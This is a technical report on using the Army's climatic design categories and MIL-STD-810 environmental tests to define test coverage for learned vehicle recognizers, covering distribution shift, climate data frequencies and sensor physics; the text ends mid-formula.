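# Army climatic design categories and test coverage for machine-learned recognition

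## What would it mean to cover the operating conditions of a learned recognizer?

The United States Army designs and tests its equipment for four climatic categories on land: hot, basic, cold and severe cold. The hot category includes both hot-dry and hot-humid conditions. Military reference documents give the temperature, humidity and sunshine in each category, and how often the more extreme values occur. An engineer choosing a battery or a lubricant for a truck can look up how cold the air gets in the category where soldiers will drive it. Ryerson, Page and colleagues, in *Applied Climatology Guidance for Development of Army Materiel for World Wide Use*, trace the practice to 1942, when the Army's supply branch put the climatologist and Antarctic expert Paul Siple in charge of a new section that studied climates and test sites.

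Some equipment now contains a learned recognizer, which is software that detects or classifies objects in sensor data using a model fitted to examples instead of following hand-written rules. One example is a program that marks the vehicles in pictures from a drone's camera. The Army needs to know under which conditions to test this software, and it already has a list of climates. Whether that list is adequate depends on how learned recognizers fail, which differs from how batteries fail.

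### Fitting a model to examples

To build a vehicle detector, people first collect images and draw a box around every vehicle in them. The model is a function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. It takes an image and returns boxes, each with a score for how strongly the model rates it as a vehicle. A training program compares these boxes with the ones people drew, computes the error as a single number (the loss), and shifts every parameter slightly to reduce the loss. It repeats this many times over all the training images to find the parameters θ that minimize the average of L(f_θ(x), y) across those images, where x is an image, y is its label, f_θ is the model and L is the loss. Engineers then measure accuracy on images they held back from training.

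That procedure doesn't specify which features define a vehicle, so any regularity that separates the classes in the training images lowers the loss, whether it is in the object or the background. Shaya (2026) measured this on radar images of the ground in a single-author preprint, *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle*. One set, MSTAR, shows ten types of military vehicle. Shaya blanked out the middle of every image, including the vehicle, and trained and tested a network on the thin frame of ground that remained. The network still identified the correct vehicle type 73.3 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent for guessing.

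A background that helps recognition in one place can hurt it in another. Shaya also trained a network on two plain scenes, sandstone and bare soil, from a newer dataset of 40 civilian vehicle types, and tested it on factory, urban and woodland scenes. Accuracy was 96.8 percent on held-back images from the training scenes and 22.8 percent on the new ones. Training and testing on only a square around the vehicle raised accuracy on the new scenes to 30.8 percent. So the background misled the network, but removing most of it recovered only a small part of the loss, and the rest must come from other differences between the scenes.

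Distribution shift is a difference between the data engineers train a model on and the data it receives in use. A score on held-back images estimates accuracy on other images only to the extent that they resemble the held-back ones. *Adapting Vehicle Detectors for Aerial Imagery to Unseen Domains with Weak Supervision* (Fang, Jeon and colleagues, 2025) attributes the shift between regions to differences in environmental conditions, urban layouts, road networks, vehicle types, and image resolution, lighting and angle. Climate affects environmental conditions and perhaps lighting, but it has little to do with the other factors.

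### A summer detector in the snow

Suppose a team trains a vehicle detector on drone images of farmland taken between May and September. The vehicles are mostly dark, sharp-edged shapes on green or brown ground, and the detector learns to use that contrast. In January, snow covers the fields and the vehicles' hoods and roofs, the sun is low, and tire tracks form dark lines that were not there in July. The camera works as well as before and the vehicles are the same, but the images contain patterns that the detector did not learn to associate with vehicles. It may miss vehicles or report some where there are none.

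*SnowyLane* (2025), a study of lane detection on rural roads, found the same mechanism. It trained detectors on 10,000 summer frames, in which white roadside posts stand out against green surroundings, and tested them on snow-covered roads, where the posts are white on white. Performance dropped, though some accuracy figures stayed high on lightly snow-covered roads because the painted lane markings still showed through.

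It is hard to measure outdoors how much of such a drop is due to the weather, because recordings from different seasons rarely show the same scene. Lenhard, Weinmann and Koch (2026), in *Beyond Clear Skies*, avoided this problem by taking computer-generated urban scenes with a drone in flight and rendering them again with snow, fog or rain, keeping the camera position and flight path the same. For detectors trained without such weather, the share of missed drones was 15.8 percentage points higher in snow and 12.7 higher in fog than on the clear originals, while false alarms hardly changed. The comparison isolates the effect of the weather, but the figures do not transfer to trucks in a real field, because the snowflakes were rendered and the targets were small and flying.

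Evidence on vehicles is more mixed than the farmland example suggests. *First qualitative observations on deep learning vision model YOLO and DETR* (2023) reports a trial of ready-made detectors on road scenes from the United States and Austria. The detectors found cars fairly well even in winter, but in the snowy Austrian scenes they also reported trains, people and ships that were not there. The paper describes results on example pictures and gives no error rates.

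A recognizer can also perform poorly in snow when it was trained on similar conditions. Mokayed, Sozos and colleagues (2023), in *Nordic Vehicle Dataset (NVD)*, filmed cars from a drone over northern Sweden, mostly in snow, and trained detectors on that footage. Without extra processing of the training images, one detector found 33.7 percent of the cars in the test frames and another found 22.4 percent. The paper notes that even people have difficulty spotting cars from the air in a snowy landscape under low light. A poor score in snow may therefore mean that the training images were of the wrong kind, which more data can fix, or that the test images hold too little information, in which case more data of the same sort won't help. The score alone doesn't show which cause is responsible.

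### Operating conditions and coverage

An operating condition is a state of the sensor, the target or the surroundings under which a recognizer must work. Radar recognition researchers have long used the term. They call the easy case, in which test images closely resemble the training images, the standard operating condition, and they call deliberate departures from it extended operating conditions. In the newer radar dataset that Shaya used, the extended conditions are changes in scene, the angle at which the radar looks down, the direction from which it views the vehicle, radar band and polarization, but not temperature. Lenhard and Koch's group instead uses the term "operational design domain" for the "range of visual, environmental, and operational conditions" in which detection has to stay reliable, which is close to the full set of a recognizer's operating conditions.

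Many operating conditions are scene-level factors, meaning properties of what the sensor sees, such as light, background, visibility and the target's pose. Others, such as air temperature, are not. A camera must run at the temperature of the air around it, but clear air at −30 °C looks the same in an ordinary photograph as clear air at −5 °C. Snow on the ground is a scene-level factor at either temperature.

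Coverage is the extent to which tests include the operating conditions, and combinations of conditions, that will occur when the recognizer is used. Full coverage is difficult because there are so many combinations. Ten factors with only three levels each (low, middling or high sun, for instance) give 3¹⁰ = 59,049 combinations, and most test programs could collect images for only a tiny fraction of them. The obvious way to reduce the number of tests is to vary one factor at a time and hold the rest fixed.

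Shaya's radar experiments give a reason to distrust tests that vary one condition at a time. In one experiment, the training images included most vehicle types at the test angle but left out a few types at that angle. When the nearest training angle for the missing types was 45 degrees away, the network classified 9.0 percent of their images correctly, compared with 22.4 percent when no type had training images at the test angle. Including the other types at that angle made results worse for the missing ones because the network mostly assigned their images to types that had training images there. Testing every vehicle type at one angle and one vehicle type at every angle would cover all the types and angles but could still miss this failure.

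Three levels per factor may also be too few. In the same preprint, with the amount of training data held constant, mean accuracy was 57 percent when the test angle was 15 degrees from the nearest training angle, 39 percent at 30 degrees and 26 percent at 45 degrees. Because accuracy fell this steeply, results at two widely spaced angles are a poor guide to accuracy at the angles between them.

### Two questions about one camera

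Using a camera with a learned recognizer in a cold place requires testing both whether the equipment works in that climate and whether the model can recognize what is in the scenes there. To test the equipment, an engineer can cool it, switch it on, and check that the battery holds, the shutter or sensor responds and the computer starts, regardless of what the camera is pointed at. Testing the model requires pictures of the right scenes with known contents, and someone can do it in a warm office.

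The questions can have very different answers. In *Beyond Clear Skies*, simulated snow made the recognizer miss more drones. The rendering left out effects on the sensor itself, such as droplets on the lens, and a simulated camera has no battery to run down. All of the extra misses therefore belong to the second question, and a cold test of the real camera would not have revealed them.

The questions overlap when frost on a lens or heat in a sensor degrades the image without stopping the camera. The model then receives a picture unlike those in its training set, so a hardware problem becomes a distribution shift. Still, the Army wrote its climatic rules with the first question in mind. An earlier edition of its regulation (Army, 1979) lists the principal classes of materiel (military equipment and supplies) that the rules covered. The list has mechanical assemblies, electrical and electronic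 equipment, optical equipment such as rangefinders, weapons, ammunition, fuels and lubricants, and construction materials, but not software.

### The proposal and its appeal

Three documents set out the Army's approach. AR 70-38, the Army's *Research, Development, Test and Evaluation of Materiel for Worldwide Use* (2020), is the policy that assigns responsibilities and supplies the climate and, since its latest revision, terrain factors for designing and testing materiel. MIL-HDBK-310, the Department of Defense's *Global Climatic Data for Developing Military Products* (1997), is the source of climate data. MIL-STD-810, the Department of Defense's *Environmental Engineering Considerations and Laboratory Tests*, contains the test methods and a process for tailoring them by choosing the methods and levels that match what an item will meet in service.

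The proposal is to use the climatic categories as the list of test conditions for a learned recognizer. A program would count the operating conditions as covered once it had tested the recognizer for the hot (dry and humid), basic, cold and severe-cold categories.

Using the Army's climatic design categories to define coverage has practical advantages. The categories are official, so a program manager does not have to defend the choice of conditions. They cover the world's land north of 60°S, and no collection of test images comes close to that. There are only four, and four are much easier to budget for than 59,049.

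The climatic design categories are also numeric. MIL-HDBK-310 states values by frequency of occurrence, the share of hours in the worst month in which the weather reaches or passes a given value. Its figure of 49 °C for the hottest part of the world is a 1-percent value, meaning that the air is at least that hot for about 7 of the month's 744 hours. The handbook gives each category as daily cycles, hour-by-hour tables of temperature, humidity and solar radiation that a laboratory can program into a climatic chamber. Ryerson and colleagues, whose laboratory was then responsible for AR 70-38, write that such cycles are easy to include in acquisition specifications and that testers can later verify them in chambers. They also describe test centers for contrasting climates: Fort Greely in Alaska for cold, Yuma in Arizona for desert, Aberdeen in Maryland for temperate conditions, and tropical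 sites in Hawaii, Panama and Honduras.

A temperature binds a manufacturer only when a program office has worked out a value for the item and written it into the specification. The front page of MIL-HDBK-310 says not to cite it as a requirement, and its foreword says a contractor need not comply if someone does. The scope statement of MIL-STD-810 says that it imposes no design or test specifications. A requirement for a recognizer would also have to be written into the specification, and the program office would have to decide what "works in severe cold" means for software.

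Covering a recognizer's operating conditions could mean testing it in a chamber or in the field. In a chamber, the tester would run the camera and computer at severe-cold temperatures while the recognizer processed images, perhaps stored ones. In the field, the tester would take the system to a place with that climate and score it on what it found there. The field test has more to recommend it because climate and scene are related. According to MIL-HDBK-310, extreme low temperatures arise from clear skies, snow cover, calm air and a long absence of sunshine. A tester who waits in Alaska for the severe-cold temperature will therefore probably get snow on the ground and a low sun or none, which a chamber at the same temperature doesn't supply, even if the test plan doesn't mention them.

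## How are the hot-dry, basic, cold and severe-cold categories defined?

The Army's severe-cold category is represented by −51 °C, a temperature a tester might wait for in Alaska. The figure is based partly on weather records and partly on a 1969 decision about how many hours of even colder weather military planners would accept. Other figures in the Army's climatic categories also combine weather records with that decision, so a program that uses the categories as its list of test conditions adopts both.

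### From hourly readings to a design value

The Department of Defense starts from hourly readings wherever it has them. If N(t) is the average number of hours at or above temperature t at one place in a 31-day month, the frequency of occurrence is

p(t) = N(t) / (31 × 24) = N(t) / 744

The 1-percent value is the temperature that the air is at or above for 7 hours of the month. Those hours are 0.94 percent of the month, which MIL-HDBK-310 rounds up to 1 percent. The 10-percent value is the temperature with 74 hours at or above it. For cold, the analyst counts the hours at or below the temperature.

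A value that occurs 1 percent of the time in the worst month occurs less than 1 percent of the time over the year, because it is less frequent in the other months. For example, a temperature exceeded for 7.4 hours in July (1 percent of the month) and never in other months is exceeded for about 0.08 percent of the year's 8,760 hours.

For equipment that may go anywhere, the department uses the most severe area in the world that is not anomalous. It leaves out the five-minute wind of 177 knots recorded on Mount Washington, New Hampshire, in April 1934 because the site is anomalous. Height alone does not disqualify a place. The two areas that set the world's low temperatures are the central Greenland ice cap, which at 2,500 to 3,000 meters above sea level is higher than Mount Washington, and a low-lying part of Siberia between 62 and 68 degrees north.

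The analyst then chooses a share of hours and reads off the value. In the Sahara, the hottest part of the world, the air reaches 49 °C in 1 percent of the hours of the worst month, 46 °C in 5 percent and 45 °C in 10 percent. In the coldest areas it falls to −61 °C in 1 percent of the hours, −57 °C in 5 percent, −54 °C in 10 percent and −51 °C in 20 percent. The share chosen can also change which place has the most extreme value. At 1 percent, the world's highest dew point (the temperature at which moisture begins to condense, a measure of how much water the air holds) is 31 °C, at Abadan in Iran. At 5 percent it is 30 °C, at Belize City, where the air never gets as humid as at Abadan but stays humid for longer.

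The data rarely allowed this procedure in full. The department did not have enough hourly readings to rank the world's hot and cold places directly, so it estimated percentile temperatures for thousands of locations with a statistical technique and picked the most extreme areas from atlases of the results. Rain was harder because most stations record totals over three hours or more, while exposed equipment responds to the rate at a given moment. The department therefore used regression equations to estimate one-minute rates from ordinary climate records. Both the 49 °C value for the Sahara and the design value for rain are thus model estimates.

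### The starting frequencies and where they came from

As a starting point, the Department of Defense recommends setting p at 1 percent for every climatic element except low temperature (20 percent) and rain (0.5 percent). It took these values from an August 12, 1969 memorandum from the Joint Chiefs of Staff to the Secretary of Defense, which was an input to MIL-STD-210B, a forerunner of the handbook.

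| Element | Starting frequency | Hours in a 31-day month | Resulting value | Where |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High temperature | 1% | 7.4 | 49 °C | Sahara |
| Absolute humidity | 1% | 7.4 | dew point of 31 °C | Abadan, Iran |
| Wind | 1% | 7.4 | 43 knots (22 m/s), steady for a minute at 3 m | northern Scotland |
| Rain | 0.5% | 3.7 | 0.6 mm a minute | northeast Brazil; Cherrapunji, India |
| Low temperature | 20% | 148.8 | −51 °C | Greenland ice cap; Siberia |

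The last row allows twenty times as many hours as the first. Twenty percent of a 744-hour month is about 149 hours, or a little over six days. In the coldest places, the air is at −51 °C or below for that long in the worst month, and at −61 °C or below for about 7 of those hours. An item that works only down to −51 °C meets the recommendation but may still fail in Siberia for a total of about six days each winter.

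The handbook says it adds a 20-percent value because the lower temperatures, which go with the rarer frequencies, occur only in limited areas. An army can reasonably decide not to pay for protection against −61 °C everywhere when only a small area gets that cold. But the allowance is more generous than a comparison of percentages suggests, because extreme cold lasts longer than extreme heat. Extreme heat peaks for a couple of hours in the afternoon, and the equipment cools down at night. In extreme cold the sun has very little effect, and over a day the temperature rises only about 3 °C above its percentile value. The 149 hours could therefore come in a few long stretches, with no warm part of the day in which to start an engine.

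Rain gets a stricter percentage because heavy rates are widespread in the tropics and can cause trouble in many months of the year. The recommended value is 0.6 mm a minute, or 36 mm an hour. The rate rises to 1.4 mm a minute at 0.1 percent (about 45 minutes of the month) and to 2.8 mm a minute at 0.01 percent (under five minutes).

The 1997 handbook presents all of these as values for initial consideration. Earlier editions called them operational extremes. The department dropped that name and let the agency buying the equipment decide what frequency is acceptable. The agency can choose a higher or lower percentage from the list if its first choice proves too expensive or too lax.

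A monthly percentage is the wrong measure for items such as ammunition, which one day of extreme temperatures could make dangerous or permanently useless. The handbook therefore also gives long-term extremes, the temperatures that should occur at least once, for three hours or less, in about 10, 30 or 60 years. These are 53, 54 and 55 °C for heat and −65, −67 and −69 °C for cold. The evidence for them is limited. The department derived the Saharan heat values from 57 years of readings at Death Valley, California, and the 60-year cold value from only 16 years at Ojmjakon in Siberia.

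### Four categories and nine daily cycles

Few items are used everywhere, so the Department of Defense also divides the world's land into regions, based on temperature alone. According to Ryerson and colleagues, a 1952 Army regulation covered humidity, rain, snow load, wind, pressure, and blowing snow and dust as well as temperature. The 1962 revision gave less weight to everything except temperature, and the first AR 70-38, in 1969, concentrated on temperature and how it varies over the day. Testing then moved from the outdoors into chambers.

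The basic category runs from a 1-percent low of −31.7 °C (−25 °F) in its coldest parts to a 1-percent high of 43.3 °C (110 °F) in its hottest. Places whose 1-percent temperature in the worst month is above 43.3 °C are in the hot category, which reaches 49 °C (120 °F) in its hottest parts. The cold category is colder than basic, with a 1-percent low of −45.6 °C (−50 °F) in its coldest parts. Severe cold is colder still, with a 20-percent value of −51 °C (−60 °F).

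The figures for cold and severe cold therefore use different frequencies, so the listed values of −46 °C and −51 °C understate the difference between the categories. At a frequency of 1 percent for both, the severe-cold value is −61 °C, and the gap is about 15 °C instead of about 5 °C.

Each figure also describes the harshest conditions in its category, and most of the category is milder. The scheme works because an item that survives the harshest conditions will usually survive the milder ones. This is a fair assumption for a battery, but whether it holds for a learned recognizer is discussed later in this report.

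The handbook turns the boundary values into daily cycles for every land category except severe cold. The basic category has five cycles, the hot category two, and the cold and severe-cold categories one each. The hourly figures for the hot-dry and basic-hot cycles below come from *MIL-STD-810H Method 501.7 High Temperature*, the heat test in the Defense Department's set of laboratory methods. "Hourly table" marks an element for which the handbook has a table but no single figure in its text.

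| Category | Daily cycle | Air temperature | Humidity | Solar radiation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hot | Hot-dry | 32 to 49 °C | 3 to 8% relative humidity | intense around the peak |
| Hot | Hot-humid | up to 41 °C | dew point 29 to 31 °C all day | hourly table |
| Basic | Basic hot | 30 to 43 °C | 14 to 44% relative humidity | hourly table |
| Basic | Basic cold | 1-percent low of −31.7 °C | hourly table | hourly table |
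| Basic | Constant high humidity | nearly constant | 95% or more for long periods | negligible |
| Basic | Variable high humidity | 26 to 35 °C | 74 to 100% relative humidity | drives the daily swing |
| Basic | Cold-wet | often near 0 °C | high, with frequent rain or snow | hourly table |
| Cold | Cold | 1-percent low of −45.6 °C | hourly table | hourly table |
| Severe cold | No hourly table | 20-percent low of −51 °C, nearly constant | 100% relative humidity | minimal |

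In the hot-dry cycle, the air is coolest at 6 a.m., at 32 °C. It passes 40 °C by 10 a.m., peaks at 49 °C at 4 p.m. and is still at 42 °C at 8 p.m. Relative humidity falls from 8 percent at dawn to 3 percent in the afternoon. The handbook derives the cycle for a 5-percent day by subtracting 3 °C from every hourly temperature, and for a 10-percent day by subtracting 4 °C, leaving the other elements unchanged.

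Method 501.7 also lists induced conditions, which are the air temperatures around equipment in storage or transit when heated by the sun. These reach 71 °C in the hot-dry category, 22 °C above the outside air, and 63 °C in basic hot. A camera stored in a closed container in the desert has to survive 71 °C before it is used.

The daily cycles are better understood as a category's worst days, although a note in the method describes the hourly values as typical conditions on a typical day. The hot-dry table has one hourly entry at 49 °C. If every day of the month followed the table, the air would be that hot for 31 of 744 hours, or about 4 percent, but the definition allows only 1 percent. Only about seven days can therefore follow the table, in the worst month at the hottest place. The basic-hot table has three hourly entries at its 110 °F peak, so two or three such days would use up the 1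 percent.

The hot-humid cycle applies to the narrow coastal deserts along the Red Sea, the Gulf of Aden and the Persian Gulf. Its peak temperature is lower than that of the hot-dry cycle, but its dew point is 31 °C for seven hours. The hot category therefore includes both the driest heat and the most humid air in the handbook, so a report that equipment "passed hot" doesn't specify which cycle it passed.

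"Basic" is the most misleading of the names, because the category covers by far the largest land area and most of the places where the department thinks combat is most likely. Its temperatures are less extreme than those of the Sahara or Siberia, but they still span 75 °C. The constant-high-humidity cycle represents rainforest under thick cloud, where equipment may stay damp for days. The variable cycle represents open tropical country around cities such as Calcutta, where equipment gets wet and dries out as the sun comes and goes. Cold-wet conditions, with temperatures crossing the freezing point and frequent rain or snow, are most common in Western Europe, the central United States and northeastern Asia. The world's extremes of steady wind, rain, hail, blowing snow, and sand and dust also occur within the basic category.

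The cold category covers most of Canada and large parts of Alaska, Greenland, northern Scandinavia, northeastern Russia and Mongolia. Its single cycle assumes wind below 5 meters per second.

### One climate under several names

The same climates have different labels in different documents. MIL-HDBK-310 uses "regional types", while *MIL-STD-810H Method 501.7 High Temperature* uses "climatic category" in its text and "design type" in a table heading. An older handbook, the U.S. Army Materiel Command's *Engineering Design Handbook, Environmental Series, Part One, Basic Environmental Concepts* (1974), discusses three broad climates called hot-dry, hot-wet and cold. It treats a climate as a combination of many factors, and its chapter on cold covers snow cover, frost, fog and other obscurants, and frozen ground. A daily cycle, by contrast, includes mainly temperature, humidity and solar radiation.

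The Army's names go back to AR 70-38, whose earlier edition was *Research, Development, Test and Evaluation of Materiel for Extreme Climatic Conditions* (1979). Method 501.7 takes both its hot cycles from AR 70-38 and codes them A1 (hot dry) and A2 (basic hot). According to a note in the method, these cycles essentially conform to those in MIL-HDBK-310 and the corresponding NATO guidance.

NATO's scheme is STANAG 2895, an agreement among member states that the Department of Defense implemented through the handbook. It uses A for dry heat, B for humid heat and C for cold. Method 501.7 covers only high temperatures and needs only A1 and A2, so the B and C codes in this table come from the NATO scheme.

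| Category in MIL-HDBK-310 | Daily cycle in MIL-HDBK-310 | Code | Name in STANAG 2895 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hot | Hot-dry | A1 | Extreme hot dry |
| Hot | Hot-humid | B3 | Humid hot coastal desert |
| Basic | Basic hot | A2 | Hot dry |
| Basic | Constant high humidity | B1 | Wet warm |
| Basic | Variable high humidity | B2 | Wet hot |
| Basic | Basic cold | C1 | Intermediate cold |
| Basic | Cold-wet | none | no direct counterpart |
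| Cold | Cold | C2 | Cold |
| Severe cold | Severe cold | C3 | Severe cold |

"Hot dry" is the label most likely to cause a mistake, because it means A1, with a peak of 49 °C, in American documents and A2, which peaks 5 or 6 °C lower, in NATO documents. A supplier who uses the NATO definition for an American customer will deliver equipment designed for too low a peak temperature. Even Method 501.7 is inconsistent, labelling A1 "basic dry" in its table of contents and "hot dry" above the table itself. A specification is safer if it states the category code and peak temperature.

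Accounts of the Army regulation also disagree on whether it has seven or eight categories, probably because they describe different editions. Ryerson and colleagues count eight climatic design types in the 1969 edition and seven in the 1979 edition. Seven is the best-supported number for 1979 because their laboratory maintained the regulation, although theirs is a secondary account. They describe the 1979 revision as making only minor adjustments to the extreme temperatures, which does not explain what happened to the eighth type. The 1997 handbook matches neither count, with four land types, a separate type for coasts and open sea, and nine sets of conditions on land.

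### What the numbers are not for

The foreword to MIL-HDBK-310 states that its climatic data are inputs to design and test criteria, not the criteria themselves. An engineer is supposed to determine where an item will be transported, stored and operated, find the matching climatic values, and work out how the item and any vehicle or shelter around it will respond. The engineer then sets a test level using MIL-STD-810. The handbook does not cover the damage weather does to equipment or induced conditions such as the heat inside a parked vehicle.

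The temperatures also describe air, which weather stations measure in shaded, ventilated shelters about 1.5 meters above the ground. When the air in such a shelter is 49 °C, the sunlit ground outside may be 15 to 30 °C hotter, and equipment lying on it in direct sun probably has the worst exposure. In the cold, air within a few centimeters of the snow can be 4 to 5 °C colder than the air in the shelter. A sensor on the ground and a sensor on a mast can therefore operate at quite different temperatures on the same day, although the handbook gives only one.

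The department advises against using the data to develop equipment for one specific location or for an anomalous site such as a mountaintop, and refers such cases to specialists in each service. The regional values apply only to equipment that will stay within some of the regions. An item that a single exposure would make dangerous or permanently inoperable should meet the worldwide values regardless of where it will be kept. Users may interpolate between the listed frequencies but should not extrapolate beyond them.

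The most far-reaching restriction is that values for different elements need not occur at the same time or place, unless the handbook indicates that they do. The 1-percent wind occurs in northern Scotland in December, for example, and the 1-percent heat in the Sahara in summer. Even extremes from the same town may not occur together. Abadan has the highest 1-percent dew point in the world, because the wind sometimes comes off the warm Persian Gulf. It also has the lowest relative humidity in hot weather of any port for which the department had suitable data, because the wind sometimes comes off the desert. A test that combined both extremes would simulate impossible conditions.

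The daily cycles avoid this for temperature, humidity and solar radiation, and the handbook also gives a few joint figures, such as 46.1 °C with a dew point of 27.2 °C for 1 percent of the hours at Abadan. The lowest temperatures need calm air, so they do not coincide with blowing snow, which is common between −23 and −29 °C in the cold and severe-cold areas and can occur down to −40 °C. A camera tested at −51 °C will therefore probably need a second test in warmer weather to cover blowing snow.

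## What do the MIL-STD-810 tests tell us about a camera and its computer?

Whether a camera needs a blowing-snow test as well as a test at −51 °C depends on where soldiers will take it. MIL-STD-810 leaves that decision to the program office, which chooses tests through a process called tailoring. The office first writes a life cycle environmental profile, which lists the conditions an item will encounter from manufacture to disposal, with the severity and duration of each. The profile of a camera on a scout truck might include two weeks in a steel container on a dock, a winter in an unheated shed, a hot afternoon behind the windshield of a parked truck, and long days of use a meter from the engine. For each condition that could harm the camera, the office picks a test method, a procedure within it and a test level. *MIL-STD-810H Method 501.7 High Temperature* allows testers to adapt the procedures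 to the profile but not to reduce the basic requirements.

The Department of Defense designed the laboratory methods to replicate the effects of environments on equipment, not the environments themselves. If desert heat warps a rubber seal, the chamber only has to make the seal as hot as the desert would. This approach makes sense for seals and batteries, because their response depends mostly on their own temperature. But it leaves out the scene that a learned recognizer needs, and Method 501.7 has no instructions about what a camera should be pointed at.

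The latest edition of MIL-STD-810, a Department of Defense standard, appears to be revision H with Change 1, from May 2022. The American National Standards Institute's online store still listed it as the most recent version in August 2026, but a store listing is weak evidence, and this one has no document history. The heat and cold methods described below are from the 2019 issue, so Change 1 may have altered some details.

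### The high-temperature method

Before heating the item, the tester inspects it, attaches temperature sensors and checks that it works at room temperature, to get a baseline. Method 501.7 has three procedures: storage, operation, and "tactical standby", which is for equipment that has to start working soon after standing in the sun.

In the storage procedure, the tester puts the item through at least seven 24-hour cycles of heated air, using the hot-dry (A1) or basic-hot (A2) daily cycle. Each cycle stays at its maximum for about one hour, so seven cycles match the seven hours of a 1-percent value. The tester then returns the chamber to room temperature, waits for the item to reach that temperature and only then switches it on. A camera that passes has recovered from air as hot as 71 °C, but the test does not measure the quality of the pictures it would take at that temperature.

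In the operation procedure, the tester runs at least three cycles, which is normally enough for the item to reach its maximum temperature, and operates the item at that point. The item may reach that temperature after the hottest hour of the cycle, because a heavy housing warms more slowly than the air. The procedure also allows a constant temperature, but only for items close to a heat source or when the program must verify operation at one specified temperature.

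The standby procedure is the closest match to a camera in a parked truck. The tester heats the item to the highest temperature it will reach while switched off, holds it there for at least two hours after its temperature settles, and then cools the chamber to the operating temperature at 2 °C a minute or faster. The item has to start as soon as the air reaches the operating temperature. Cooling from 71 °C to 49 °C takes at most 11 minutes, so the inside of the camera will still be close to 71 °C when it starts. The tester also records how long the item takes to become operational. The method mentions air temperatures of 71 to 85 °C for compartments behind glass.

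Testers have to run the item in the operating modes that draw the most power, reproduce the heat of nearby engines or electronics, and supply whatever cooling the item has in service. For a learned recognizer, the first requirement should mean processing video at the full frame rate, because a computer showing an idle screen produces much less heat and would pass more easily.

Method 501.7 has no pass mark of its own, so the tester judges the results against the item's specification, including how much degradation it allows at the extreme temperature. A pass therefore means little unless the reader knows the procedure and the specification. If the specification only requires the camera to deliver a picture, a blurred and grainy picture passes. To cover recognition, the specification could set a maximum share of vehicles missed at 49 °C.

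### Cold, sun, water, dust and ice

The cold test in the Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-810H Method 502.7 Low Temperature* has a similar structure, but the tester can usually hold the chamber at one temperature instead of running a daily cycle. For most equipment, four hours of storage after the item's temperature settles is enough. Explosives, rubber and plastics need 72 hours because they may keep deteriorating. Glass held in a mount, such as a lens, needs at least 24 hours because it can crack slowly under a steady load (static fatigue). Some glass cracks this way only if it has already been through other tests. Besides storage and operation, the method includes a procedure in which people in heavy winter clothing set up and use the equipment. It does not simulate the cold inside an unpressurized aircraft at high altitude, so a drone camera might need a test that combines low temperature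 with low pressure.

Solar radiation has its own test method, 505.7, because the sun heats equipment unevenly. *MIL-STD-810 Method 505*, from the test laboratory D.L.S., explains that the heating is directional, that temperatures differ within the item, and that the heat absorbed depends mostly on the surface. *MIL-STD-810 Solar (Sunshine) Radiation Testing*, from the laboratory Delserro Engineering Solutions, lists weakened glued parts, loss of seal integrity and loss of calibration among the possible failures.

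Uneven heating can shift a camera's image without breaking any part. Aluminum expands by about 23 millionths of its length per °C, so if an aluminum housing 200 mm long and 100 mm deep is 10 °C warmer on top than underneath, it bends by 23 × 10⁻⁶ × 10 × 200/100 = 0.00046 radians. That angle spans 46 cm at a distance of one kilometer. If a recognizer combines pictures from a visible and a thermal camera in this housing, their views of a truck might no longer line up.

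*DLS Supports new MIL STD 810 H Blowing Rain Testing* (Military & Aerospace Electronics, 2024) lists three rain procedures in revision H: blowing rain, exaggerated rain and drip. According to *Wind and Rain Testing*, by the test laboratory Dayton T. Brown, the tests check whether covers and seals keep water out and whether the equipment still performs. The vendor CP North America, writing about the older revision G, says it can help to start with the item 10 °C warmer than the water. If sealed air cools from 30 °C to 20 °C, its pressure falls by about 3 percent, or 3.3 kilopascals. That equals the pressure of a 34 cm column of water and can draw water past a weak seal. The water may show up days later as fog on the inside of the lens.

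Method 507 tests the effects of humidity by exposing the item to cycles of warm, damp air, which can cause corrosion, swelling and condensation. The heat test, Method 501.7, is no substitute because it generally doesn't require humidity control.

CP North America's *MIL-STD-810G Part 12 Sand and Dust Method 510.5* describes separate procedures for particles below 150 micrometers and for particles of 150 to 850 micrometers. It lists effects including interference with optical characteristics and overheating when dust blocks the cooling. CP North America also describes an icing test, which covers how equipment operates under freezing rain and how well de-icing works. The test distinguishes rime, which is white or milky, from glaze, which is clear and hard. Rime on a camera window would probably hide the scene, while glaze could let a distorted picture through. Glaze may be the worse problem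 for a recognizer, since an operator is more likely to notice a white screen than a distorted picture.

### How climate reaches the image through the hardware

An image sensor counts the electrons that light frees in each pixel. Heat also frees electrons, at a rate called the dark current, and they add noise to the image. By a common rule of thumb, dark current in silicon doubles with about every 7 °C of warming. The 28 °C rise from a 21 °C room to 49 °C hot-dry air is four doublings, so the dark current becomes about 16 times larger.

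Semiconductor physics offers a check on the rule. Some dark current arises inside the pixel's light-collecting region and grows roughly in proportion to nᵢ, the density of free electrons in pure silicon. Some diffuses in from the silicon around it and grows with nᵢ². The density follows

nᵢ ∝ T^(3/2) · exp(−E / 2kT)

where T is the absolute temperature, k is Boltzmann's constant and E is silicon's energy gap, about 1.12 electronvolts. From 21 to 49 °C, nᵢ rises about 8-fold and nᵢ² about 60-fold. The rule's factor of 16 lies between the two, so it is a fair first guess for a sensor in which both mechanisms operate, but the figure for a particular sensor could be half as large or almost four times as large.

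How much the extra electrons matter depends on the light. If S is the number of electrons from light, D the dark current per second, t the exposure time and R the noise of the readout electronics, the signal-to-noise ratio of a pixel is

SNR = S / √(S + D·t + R²)

The table uses made-up but plausible values, with a readout noise of 2 electrons and a dark current of 50 electrons a second in 21 °C air. The daylight exposure collects 5,000 electrons in a thousandth of a second, and the night exposure collects 20 in a thirtieth of a second.

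| Air temperature | Dark current (electrons a second) | Daylight SNR | Night SNR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 °C | 50 | 70.7 | 3.9 |
| 42 °C | 400 | 70.7 | 3.3 |
| 49 °C | 800 | 70.7 | 2.8 |

Heat makes no visible difference in daylight, but in the dark the ratio falls by 29 percent at 49 °C. The hot-dry cycle reaches 49 °C at 4 p.m., in full sun, and cools to 42 °C around nightfall, when the loss is 17 percent. Testing only at the afternoon peak would therefore miss the noise problem. Simulating night at 49 °C would combine darkness with a temperature that the category reaches only in daylight.

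Cold reduces dark current, but it can do more harm than heat to focus. When a lens changes temperature by ΔT, its focal length f changes by approximately

Δf = f · [α − (dn/dT) / (n − 1)] · ΔT

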